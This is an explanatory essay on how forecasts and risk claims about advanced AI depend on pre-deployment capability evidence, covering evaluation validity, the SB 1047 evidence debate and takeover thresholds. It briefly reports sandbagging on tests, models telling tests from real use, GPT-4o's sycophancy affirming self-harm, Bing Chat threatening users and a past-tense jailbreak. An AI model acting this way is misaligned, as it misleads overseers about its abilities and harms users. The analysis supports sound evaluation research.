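# How forecasts and risk claims about advanced AI are tied to evidence of capability before deployment

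## What a capability gap is and why forecasts depend on it

A capability gap is the difference in ability between an artificial intelligence (AI) system and a stated comparison, which may be a group of people, another AI system, or the level of ability that a particular harm requires. Most public statements about the dangers of advanced AI depend on estimates of such gaps. A company that calls its new model safe to release relies on some view of how able the model is, even if it doesn't state that view. So does a scientist who warns that the next model will help people build weapons.

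Advanced AI systems are general-purpose. Developers train one model on very large amounts of data, and the same model can then write software, answer chemistry questions or summarise a contract. They don't specify its functions in advance, as an engineer does for a lift or a pump, so they learn what a new model can do largely by testing it. A lot of money depends on the results. Existing laws and company commitments require developers to assess risks, and according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), these assessments determine whether companies can deploy systems that cost billions of dollars.

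### Capability, propensity and risk

A model has a capability, roughly, if it would usually succeed at a task if it tried. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines capability this way, allowing for unfavourable conditions, and distinguishes it from propensity, which is what a model tends to do. For example, a model that can instruct somebody in developing a biological weapon but refrains from doing so has the capability without the propensity.

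The definition includes "usually" because a single attempt, whether a lucky success or a failure, does not show whether a system has an ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful display. For example, a good chess app can lose to a child on its beginner setting but beat the world champion at full strength. Someone who tested only the beginner setting would record the app's performance accurately but badly underestimate its competence.

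Propensities also affect test scores. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) compares systems that have similar capabilities but differ in traits such as risk aversion or a tendency to give opinions on matters outside their knowledge. These traits changed how well the systems did on tasks in predictable ways, so a lower score can reflect caution as well as inability.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. A very capable model may therefore pose little risk of a given harm if nobody has a motive to cause it, or if the harm also needs materials that are hard to get. A risk claim is a statement that a system or a kind of system could or could not cause a given harm. Such a claim can hardly omit an estimate of capability, but it always depends on other factors as well.

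Some researchers would still put capability first. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it applies them harmfully of its own accord. This rule makes sense because a malicious user can supply the intent that the model lacks, but it becomes less useful as models improve. Once most leading models have the capability in question, the rule no longer distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones, and evaluators have to turn to propensities and safeguards. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young expect this shift.

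### Three comparisons

Calling a system "highly capable" is uninformative without a comparison. At full strength on an ordinary phone, a chess app is far better than any human player but worse than the best chess programs running on large servers. Suppose the organiser of a local tournament is worried about cheating. To cheat with the app, a player needs it to find better moves than the opponent, which it does easily, and needs to receive those moves at the board unnoticed, which the app cannot arrange. The app alone therefore falls short of what this harm requires. An accomplice and a hidden earpiece would close the gap without any change to the software. Shevlane and colleagues make the same point about dangerous AI capabilities, some of which the user or other people can supply.

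Current writing on AI risk makes the same three comparisons, often without labelling them. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) compares AI with people when it reports that leading language models have surpassed PhD-level experts in helping to develop virology laboratory protocols. It also compares AI systems with each other, putting open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, depending on the capability. That lag gives a rough idea of how soon an ability now held by a few companies will be available to anyone, with safeguards that are easy to remove.

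For the comparison with harm, developers look for bottlenecks, the skills or knowledge that experts judge a would-be attacker must gain before causing severe damage. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of testing practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of laboratory skill. If novices can't make a biological weapon because they lack this skill, testers should find out whether the model enables them to carry out laboratory procedures.

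In practice, testers often use one comparison in place of another. The Forum describes human expert performance as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. If a novice using the model does much worse than an expert on the key technical tasks, testers can take this as evidence that the bottleneck remains. This assumes, as the Forum states, that the risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level, which is plausible for a weapon that few people know how to make but much less plausible for email fraud, where fluent writing in large quantities may be enough. Inferring high risk from expert-level scores is no safer, because a model that outscores experts on written questions may still leave an attacker without the materials or the practical skill.

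Developers also judge new models by comparing them with earlier ones. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than a model they already judged safe to release, they may conclude that the new one is acceptable too. This takes little effort and is often sound, but any mistake in the earlier judgement carries over to the new one.

Each of these gaps varies by task and subject, so a single number can't describe it. The International AI Safety Report calls current capabilities "jagged", meaning that a system may excel at hard tasks and fail at easier ones. In one study it cites, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia, so an average would misrepresent their performance on both.

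### The terms used in testing

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks make it easy to compare systems but cover only what their designers thought to include. Red-teaming is an open-ended search for harmful abilities or failures that fixed tests may miss, in which testers adapt their attempts to the system. Both depend on elicitation, which is testers' efforts to get a system to show its full ability.

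A human baseline is the measured performance of specified people, under stated conditions, on the same tasks given to an AI system. Without one, a claim that the system performs at "expert level" rests on impression. Baselines are also used to calculate a system's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people.

A threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, that triggers a stated response, such as stronger safeguards or a delayed release. Several developers have set one at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

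Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds to what people can already do with existing tools. For example, one more chess app adds almost nothing to the risk of cheating, because every player can already get one. Uplift trials, which compare people who have the AI system with people who do not, come closest to measuring marginal risk directly.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standards that other industries use, in which "risk evaluation" means deciding whether a risk is significant and acceptable. For AI developers, however, an "evaluation" is usually a test of a model, so a company can complete hundreds of evaluations without ever making that decision.

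### From forecast to decision

Shevlane and colleagues described an early version of the process for using tests to inform decisions. Before a large training run, developers study weaker models and try to forecast the planned model's capabilities. They then test the new model during and after training. The results feed a risk assessment, which informs decisions about further training, deployment and security. Each step depends on the one before it, so an error at any step affects all the later ones.

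Forecasts fail when a new model has an ability that its weaker predecessors showed no sign of. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) acknowledges that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge. A forecaster may also predict a benchmark score correctly but be wrong about the ability the benchmark was meant to measure. Developers most need forecasts when models approach a threshold, but the Frontier Model Forum says extrapolation becomes less reliable at that point, when a small rise in the score may correspond to real progress towards a dangerous ability.

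A test score can overstate or understate what a model can do. If the test questions were in the training data, the model may reproduce memorised answers and score too high. If the model refuses to answer or deliberately underperforms (testers call this "sandbagging"), it will score too low. The Forum therefore advises testers to find out why a score is low before they treat it as a sign of inability.

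Most of the judgement lies in moving from a score to a risk claim. Tests of hacking ability, for instance, often use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the system must find hidden information in a practice target. These reproduce only part of a real attack. Benchmarks also leave out real-world obstacles, such as restricted access to hazardous materials, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Other omissions make it look less dangerous. Testers usually examine one model at a time, but an attacker could combine ideas from one model with working instructions from another, even if each had failed the test by itself.

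A sound risk claim may not lead to a sound decision. A company that discovers worrying behaviour might act quickly, or might play it down in favour of other priorities. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) observes that some companies have recently revised their safety frameworks when systems crossed earlier thresholds. Such a revision may reflect better understanding, or it may only relax the threshold. Outsiders have little way of telling which, because there is no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

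### Why the timing matters

Regulators can consult a record of accidents and side effects for aircraft and medicines already in use. Before an AI model is deployed, or put into operational use, it has no such record, so tests have to take its place. Tests are an imperfect substitute because users find applications and ways of prompting that no tester tried. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to detect that a version of its GPT-4o model was excessively sycophantic, or too ready to agree with and flatter users. After release, it affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. The fault was one of propensity, or how the model tends to behave, but capabilities can also surface after release. The Frontier Model Forum warns that abilities out of reach at launch may become accessible months later through better prompts or tools, so a test result is valid only for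 a limited time. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it if such abilities emerge after release.

A forecast starts with even less evidence, because nobody can test a system that does not exist yet. Forecasters have to work from earlier models, trends and expert opinion. Policymakers may choose the wrong measures if they act at once, but waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed to harm. The International AI Safety Report calls this the "evidence dilemma".

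### The evaluation gap

The same report uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". This is easy to confuse with a capability gap, which is the difference in capability between a system and whatever people compare it with.

Bengio and colleagues trace the evaluation gap to several weaknesses in current tests. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model can often reach the right answer by a shortcut. Even a good score may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. When researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of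 more reliable models. Testers also cannot foresee every way a system may fail. For example, users could get around some models' safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

Tests tend to overstate how useful a system is, because systems often do worse in ordinary working conditions than in controlled ones. For claims about danger, the greater worry is that tests will miss something. Models now distinguish more often between a test and real use, and the Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) notes that the worst behaviour found in testing is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. A buyer and a safety official therefore have reason to correct the same results in opposite directions.

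## Should a risk claim wait for a capability estimate?

Capability estimates take a lot of work and are easy to misread, so it matters whether people should have to produce one before they make a risk claim, or at least before a government acts on the claim. This became a public dispute in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most capable models to write and follow safety plans. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and said that California's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) counts the veto among several recent calls for "evidence-based" policy from people who don't always agree with each other.

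### The evidence dilemma

The dispute stems from the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. Bengio and colleagues say the dilemma arises because AI capabilities change quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects. Waiting may not remove the uncertainty, because by the time researchers understand one generation of models, many users will have moved on to the next.

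Researchers can study some harms after they happen. Bengio and colleagues describe fraud and blackmail with AI-generated content as well documented, although systematic data on how common they are are scarce. Catastrophes are different because regulation is meant to prevent them from happening even once. The AI policy publication Transformer made this point during the debate over SB 1047, when nobody had yet seen an AI system help an amateur make a biological weapon.

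Capability estimates are useful here because testers can find out whether a model gives an amateur real help before anybody uses it to build a weapon. Some critics of SB 1047 asked for evidence of harm instead. In a letter to Newsom that Casper and colleagues quote, Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or harmful weapons resulting from advanced models. For harms of this kind, that evidence would come too late. A demand for evidence of capability is weaker and more reasonable, and most of what follows concerns it.

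### The case for waiting

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, gave a careful version of the case for waiting. The paper has seventeen authors, most of them academic computer scientists. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A demanding law that misjudges a risk can do more harm than good.
2. Lawmakers can't tell whether a law misjudges a risk unless they understand the risk.
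3. Scientific understanding of AI risks is quite limited.
4. Lawmakers should therefore not pass demanding laws until the evidence about the risks meets a high standard.

The conclusion applies only to what Bommasani and colleagues call "highly committal" policy, so it leaves room for lighter rules and for warnings about risks that haven't been measured. They give such a warning themselves. They expect much more powerful and riskier models to appear in the near future, and so argue for an early warning system that combines laboratory tests with monitoring after release. This seems reasonable, because somebody has to suspect a danger before anyone will pay for a test of it.

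The argument is weak partly because it assumes that a mistaken law would do more harm than a delay. Whether it would depends on the size of the risk, which its proponents say nobody knows well. The argument also doesn't specify what evidence would be enough. Bommasani and colleagues list milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks and research on the marginal risk of each. Casper and colleagues call these unworkably vague and point out that a large published database of AI risks arguably met the taxonomy milestone before the paper came out. If nobody can tell when the evidence has met the standard, opponents of a law can always say that it hasn't.

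*Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024) draws a broader conclusion from similar premises. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that existing law covers every computer system, and that governments should depart from it only once they understand the marginal risks of AI. He uses "marginal risk" unusually narrowly, to mean a new class of risk that existing policy can't handle. An AI system that made an old crime much more common might not pose a marginal risk under that definition.

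Casado's evidence consists largely of false alarms. Many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, yet by 2024 far more powerful models had been in use for years with, in Casado's judgement, minimal effects on security threats. People also predicted that deepfakes would skew that year's US presidential election, and Casado had seen no meaningful example of it. This record is a good reason to ask anyone who raises a new alarm for better evidence than a general impression of the model's power, but it is a poor guide to models with abilities that GPT-2 lacked. The record has also changed since Casado wrote. According to Bengio and colleagues, criminal groups and state-associated attackers now use general-purpose AI in their operations.

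*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on an online forum, also objects to the marginal-risk test on moral grounds. It compares an AI developer to a careless biology laboratory that has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. According to the post, the test allows a developer to feel responsible only for the danger it adds to what others are already doing. The comparison is imperfect because accident risks add up. A tenth careless laboratory adds nearly as much danger as the first, so it would fail a marginal-risk test. The objection is stronger for misuse. Once people can download one dangerous model, a second gives an attacker little extra help, and each developer can excuse itself by pointing to the others. Measuring marginal risk still makes sense when deciding whether one release changes anything, but it doesn't show whether the overall risk is acceptable.

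### Probabilities of catastrophe

Calls to restrict AI often cite a probability that it will cause human extinction. Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology newsletter, 2024) that governments should not use these numbers. They start from the principle that a state owes people a justification when it limits their freedom, for example by restricting the release of open models. They conclude that a forecaster whose number supports such a policy must be able to explain where the number came from.

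They then consider what an estimate of extinction risk could be based on. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of a reference class of similar drivers. Extinction caused by AI has no such class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither helps to predict whether somebody will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Forecasters could also use a reliable theory instead of past cases. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls with size. No comparable theory covers technological progress and its governance.

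This leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions, tried to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a chart of the results.

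Narayanan and Kapoor show why track records can't be used to choose between forecasters of rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. But if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only about one event in a hundred, and even there the expected difference in score is small. If ε is the 1% floor, the average gap in score across all events is of order ε² under the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Random variation in the scores is much larger, with a variance of about 0.1, and its effect on the average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts. Telling the two apart therefore takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts,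 or a hundred million. Under the Brier rule, which uses squared errors, it takes about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make people accountable, since others can track who predicts AI progress accurately. This is right about AI progress, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept such forecasts. But it doesn't answer the point about rare events, because someone with a good record of predicting benchmark scores could still be very wrong about the chance of extinction, and the record wouldn't show it.

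The argument is strong but limited. It undermines low estimates of extinction risk as well as high ones, so it gives no reason to think the risk is small. It also doesn't apply to capability estimates. Without estimating the probability of extinction, testers can check whether a particular model can guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since put more weight on measurement. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani announced a new research organisation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and want to test claims about it to get early warning of the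 effects. People who cite Narayanan and Kapoor to dismiss unmeasured risks should take into account that they are now trying to measure this one. Their approach fits the 2024 essay, which recommended policies that would help across a range of risk estimates and asked for evaluations closer to real work.

### The case against waiting

Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable. They object to waiting for it while the companies that a law would affect control much of it. Their argument can be set out like this:

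1. Existing research on AI systematically neglects some harms.
2. Developers have reasons not to publish, or even write down, what they know about dangers.
3. Waiting corrects neither problem.
4. Some rules would make developers produce evidence at a low cost.
5. Governments should therefore adopt those rules now, and the lack of evidence is a reason to do so.

They give several examples of neglect. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices that had led to them, so other researchers could not learn from the incident. Some harms are also harder to study. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult a demographic group, but subtler biases in how it describes people tend to survive the training. A record of success can also hide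 a danger. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful missions helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings before it exploded in 1986.

These examples do show that the evidence is incomplete. It is harder to say whether the evidence overall makes AI look safer than it is, because Casper and colleagues list only biases that would hide harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe some that exaggerate the risk. People who choose a career in AI tend to believe that it will change the world, and some people in AI safety treat a high estimate of doom as a sign of commitment. Both papers give good reasons to collect better evidence, but neither justifies simply raising or lowering one's estimate of the risk.

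The premise about record-keeping is more persuasive. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against putting safety concerns in writing, because an opposing lawyer may use the documents in court. They cite *Grimshaw v. Ford* as a case that a company lost because of such records. If a company can avoid liability by not knowing about a risk, a policy of waiting for it to volunteer evidence rewards it for not looking for that evidence.

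The paper's best-known comparison is with tobacco and fossil fuels. Casper and colleagues print three unattributed calls to wait for evidence before acting, and invite readers to guess who wrote them. They come from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 article by Fred Singer against action on climate change, and the 2024 letter about SB 1047. Casper and colleagues also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped run the company's campaign of delay and later turned against it. He came to regard the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

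The comparison shows that an industry can exploit the demand for more evidence, and that a reader should look at who is making it. It doesn't show that the critics of SB 1047 were wrong, since people who are right to ask for more evidence will use similar wording. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* had seventeen authors, and Casper and colleagues found that five of them, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. This is a fair criticism of the article, but it doesn't refute the argument.

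A demand for proof of harm could delay action on AI for even longer than it did on tobacco. Smokers were already dying in 1965, and researchers could count the deaths, but that evidence doesn't exist for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

### Rules that produce evidence

Much of the disagreement disappears once the kind of rule is specified. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these help supply the missing understanding.

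They propose fifteen goals of this sort. Developers would have to register their most capable systems with the government, assess the risks, let an independent party assess them too, and report serious incidents. They would also have to document their computing resources, security measures and shutdown procedures. The law would protect whistleblowers, and courts could compare a defendant's documentation with its competitors'. Adopting these measures doesn't require assuming that any particular risk is real.

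Many proposals apply such duties only to systems whose development exceeds a set amount of computing power or money. Bommasani and colleagues object that no solid evidence supports the thresholds in existing rules. Casper and colleagues agree that computing power is a poor proxy for danger, and would want more care if the rule banned something. But if the rule only requires registration, they consider the burden of a badly chosen threshold negligible, because it means that some companies do unnecessary paperwork.

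They answer two objections to the programme as a whole. One is that it would burden developers. They reply that process rules usually cost much less than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding of the practices. This reply is convincing for registration and incident reports, but less so for independent assessments, which take time and require access to sensitive systems. A company that has made a voluntary promise may also still object to a duty that a court can enforce.

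The other objection is that a reporting duty will eventually lead to a ban. Casper and colleagues reply that a ban would follow only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democratic society should not be protected from information about what it consumes. This seems right in principle, but it assumes that policymakers will interpret the information correctly. A model may get an alarming benchmark score because the test left out most of the obstacles a real attacker would face. Policymakers who require this evidence therefore also need people who can interpret it.

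The two sides have moved closer since 2024. In *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), an interview published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Bommasani said that policy should speed up the production of evidence so that a lack of it doesn't paralyse governments. He also acknowledged that people have used the desire for evidence to obstruct regulation. His position is very close to that of Casper and colleagues.

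Casado's position remains further from the others. If governments may not add any rule until they understand marginal risk, they may not require the disclosures that would help them understand it. Outside researchers can still test released models without a new law, but they can't see a developer's internal results or study a model before release, when the evidence would be most useful.

### How much advantage would be enough?

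The most extreme risk claim is that superhuman AI could take control of the future from humanity. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts uses "superhuman" to mean somewhat more capable than the most capable human. She points out that being able to outthink any individual is very different from being able to overpower everyone together, and the word doesn't indicate how large an advantage that would take. An estimate of how capable current systems are would not settle that question.

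Grace's main reason is that people owe most of their power to society. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while a person of average intelligence today can order drinks from across the world. Accumulated knowledge and cooperation make the difference. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. By the same reasoning, we should not expect one AI system a little cleverer than von Neumann to produce new weapons by itself.

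The claim also omits several other quantities. One is the strength of the human competitors, which grows as AI improves because people use AI tools too. An AI art system would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist using the image generators of late 2022. Another is how much room a task leaves for improving on human performance. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a careful adult, and AI probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can. A third is the total amount of AI labour. Grace writes that systems that together amount to slightly more than one von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but that systems equal to a million present-day civilisations probably could.

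Grace's examples suggest some replies. AI systems may be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating with each other. If so, they would have the advantages of a society without joining ours. For some problems, humanity can do no more than its best individual. If no mathematician can solve a problem, the first AI system that solves it has surpassed everyone at that task, even if it is only slightly better than the best mathematician. Grace also guesses that many important tasks could be done much better than humans do them.

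People who find the original argument convincing usually reply that once AI systems can do AI research, they will quickly build better ones, so their advantage would be only "somewhat" superhuman for a short time. If so, exactly how large an advantage would be enough hardly matters. Grace answers that feedback loops run at very different rates. Technology has long helped people improve technology without causing explosive progress, so the argument needs evidence that this loop is fast.

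Researchers can study the speed of that loop. Kapoor and colleagues report that most tests of progress towards self-improving AI use tasks with easily checked results, on which AI has advanced rapidly. They see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The team plans to repeat the exercise with newer models, which is sensible because such results can go out of date quickly.

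Grace's objection shows that the risk claim is incomplete but doesn't refute it. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern but doesn't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

### Three kinds of claim

Whether it is fair to ask for a capability estimate depends on what the risk claim is about.

| Subject of the claim | Example | What one can fairly ask for |
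|---|---|---|
| A tested system | "This model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus." | Test results for that model, with a stated comparison |
| The next system | "Next year's models will be able to do this." | A forecast with a range, its reasoning, and an outcome that people can check |
| Any system above some level | "An AI that could outplan every human institution could take control from them." | An account of the ability that the harm requires, and why less would not be enough |

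The case for requiring a measurement is strongest when the model already exists and can be tested. But an outside scientist who suspects a danger may have no access to the model, and it would be unfair to dismiss the concern because the developer hasn't published its test results. The scientist should explain the suspicion, and the developer, who can check it, should provide the measurement.

Nobody can measure the next system before it is built, so claims about it have to rely on forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasting AI milestones is achievable and useful, but warn that the outcome being forecast has to be meaningful. In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but didn't think it mattered much for policy, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams,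 which doesn't show whether AI can replace workers.

A claim about any system above some capability level doesn't predict that anyone will build such a system, and test results for current models can neither establish nor refute it. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* makes a related point about data on harm. A trend line drawn through deaths caused by AI so far would probably yield a very low risk of extinction, but it would describe present technology, not the future technology that people worry about. Readers can still ask for an estimate of the capability level required, which Grace found missing.

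Many warnings combine two claims. Someone who says that AI will probably overpower humanity within ten years is claiming that a certain level of ability would be enough to do so, and that developers will reach that level within that period. Good evidence for one claim doesn't support the other. The first needs evidence about what an AI would have to be able to do, and the second needs evidence about the pace of progress, such as a trend in test scores.

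### Claims of safety

A statement that a system could not cause a harm is also a risk claim, and readers should ask the same questions about it. Casado writes that AI "appears to be tremendously safe", and mentions cars that drive more safely than people and computers that diagnose better than doctors. Measurements could support both examples, but each concerns particular systems doing a particular job, so neither shows whether a general-purpose model can help somebody make a weapon. Casado also holds that research has not yet established the marginal risks of AI, which would mean it has not established that they are small.

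Measurements can also overstate what a system can do. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) discusses a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's internal validation but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

Some developers have acted on a possible risk without first showing that their models were dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

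Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their risk estimates, while those who oppose restrictions need not. This has some force as a principle about coercion, although releasing a dangerous model also imposes risk on people who never agreed to it. But it doesn't establish whether a factual claim is true. In the same essay, they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader, objected in a comment on the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that a policy would raise it. Englander added that the opposite conclusion doesn't follow either.

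The same applies to reassurance about very advanced systems. Grace suggests that AI might fail to gain power because people would deny it property, votes and trust. Anyone who claims safety on this basis would need to show that people would keep withholding these things even when handing over control was profitable.

### Conditional claims

A conditional claim has the basic form "if an AI model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place", so it doesn't require predicting when the capability will appear. Transformer attributes this form to several people and organisations, including the writer Holden Karnofsky. For example, if a model could replace an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons, its developer might release it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer would also have to store the model so securely that terrorists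 would be very unlikely to steal it.

Bommasani and colleagues propose something similar, a "blueprint" that matches possible conditions, including specific model capabilities, to policy responses. This lets people agree on a response even if they disagree about whether they will ever need it. A sceptic who expects the capability never to appear gives up little by agreeing, because developers only have to make plans and test their models until the capability appears. Someone who expects it next year gets a commitment to respond before it arrives.

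This is probably the best available compromise, but people disagree about who should set the conditions and enforce them. Companies could make voluntary commitments, governments could require companies to write their own and keep to them, or governments could write them. Transformer favours the second option, which SB 1047 took. It cites reports of rushed safety testing at OpenAI as a sign that companies will break voluntary promises under competitive pressure, and argues that lawmakers who start only after a model has crossed the threshold may need another 24 months. It also argues against writing the details into law, because researchers know too little about which capabilities are dangerous.

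The capability that should trigger a commitment is easier to choose for some harms than for others. Experts can describe the help that a would-be weapon maker needs, but nobody has worked out what level of ability would be enough for an AI takeover. A commitment about takeover would therefore have to use an earlier warning sign, such as the ability to automate AI research, and people would disagree about how early it should be.

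The hardest case is an inconclusive test. "If a model has capability X" may mean that safeguards apply once someone has shown that the model has it, or that they apply until someone has ruled it out. The two readings agree when results are clear. With inconclusive results like those of 2025, the first reading would have let developers release their models without extra safeguards, while the second would have required them. If a commitment doesn't specify which reading applies, the developer can choose one after seeing the results.

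## Stating the claim: the threshold and the comparison

A test can't count for or against the claim "this model is dangerous" or "this model is safe" until the speaker specifies who would use the model, for what task, with what resources, how often they would succeed, compared with what, and as of what date. Otherwise, if testers find that the model can't do one harmful thing, the speaker may have meant another. If they find that it can, a critic may reply that a textbook would have helped just as much.

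This invented claim states both a threshold and a comparison. "Novices who have this model, six weeks and a teaching laboratory will complete a harmless stand-in for the dangerous procedure at least 10% of the time. Similar novices with only the internet will complete it about 5% of the time. This holds for the model and tools available in June 2026." The claim may well be false, but a trial could disprove it.

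| Part | In this claim | What can go wrong if the speaker omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Novices | Testers study experts, who may need no help or may get more out of the model |
| Task | A stand-in for the whole procedure | Good answers to written questions pass for practical ability |
| Comparison | Similar novices with only the internet | The model gets credit for what people could do anyway |
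| Success rate | At least 10%, against 5% | One lucky success, or one failure, settles the argument |
| Resources | Six weeks and a teaching laboratory | Nearly anything becomes possible with enough time and money |
| Date | June 2026 | Better tools later make the result out of date, and nobody notices |

The 10% threshold depends on how many people would try and how bad one success would be, so testing can't supply it. If twenty people a year tried to cause mass deaths, a 10% success rate would mean two catastrophes a year, and almost any lower threshold would be easier to defend. A fraudster who sends a million emails may profit even if only one in ten thousand succeeds. A threshold that isn't based on estimates of attempts and harm is therefore close to arbitrary, even if it looks precise.

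### Does the test match the claim?

*Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford University policy brief (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), suggests that readers assessing someone else's claim ask what the developer claims, what the developer tested, and whether the two match. It distinguishes a criterion, such as accuracy in arithmetic, which testers can measure directly, from a construct, such as intelligence, which they can't. A high score on a standard mathematics test is good evidence that a model can replace a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent.

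Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA as their main example. It is a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions on which even experts with PhDs score only 65%. A high score largely supports the claim that a model can answer hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives weaker support to a claim about specialised science in general, which would need tests in other fields, such as medicine and engineering, and questions without listed answers. Some developers have inferred graduate-level reasoning from GPQA scores, a claim that Salaudeen and colleagues find largely unsupported. They would want evidence that, among other things, GPQA scores correlate with results in real graduate exams and the ability carries over to logical puzzles or philosophy.

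They describe five ways in which a test can fail to support a claim, and these apply to the invented laboratory claim too:

- The trial may leave out part of the task, such as obtaining materials (content validity).
- Its results may disagree with an established measure of the same thing (criterion validity).
- It may measure something else, such as patience with instructions (construct validity).
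- Its student volunteers may differ from determined attackers (external validity).
- People may use the result in a way that does damage, for instance by dropping a safeguard (consequential validity).

Criterion validity is especially hard to establish for dangerous abilities. Researchers can check exam scores against later job performance, but they have no large record of successful weapon-making to check a laboratory trial against.

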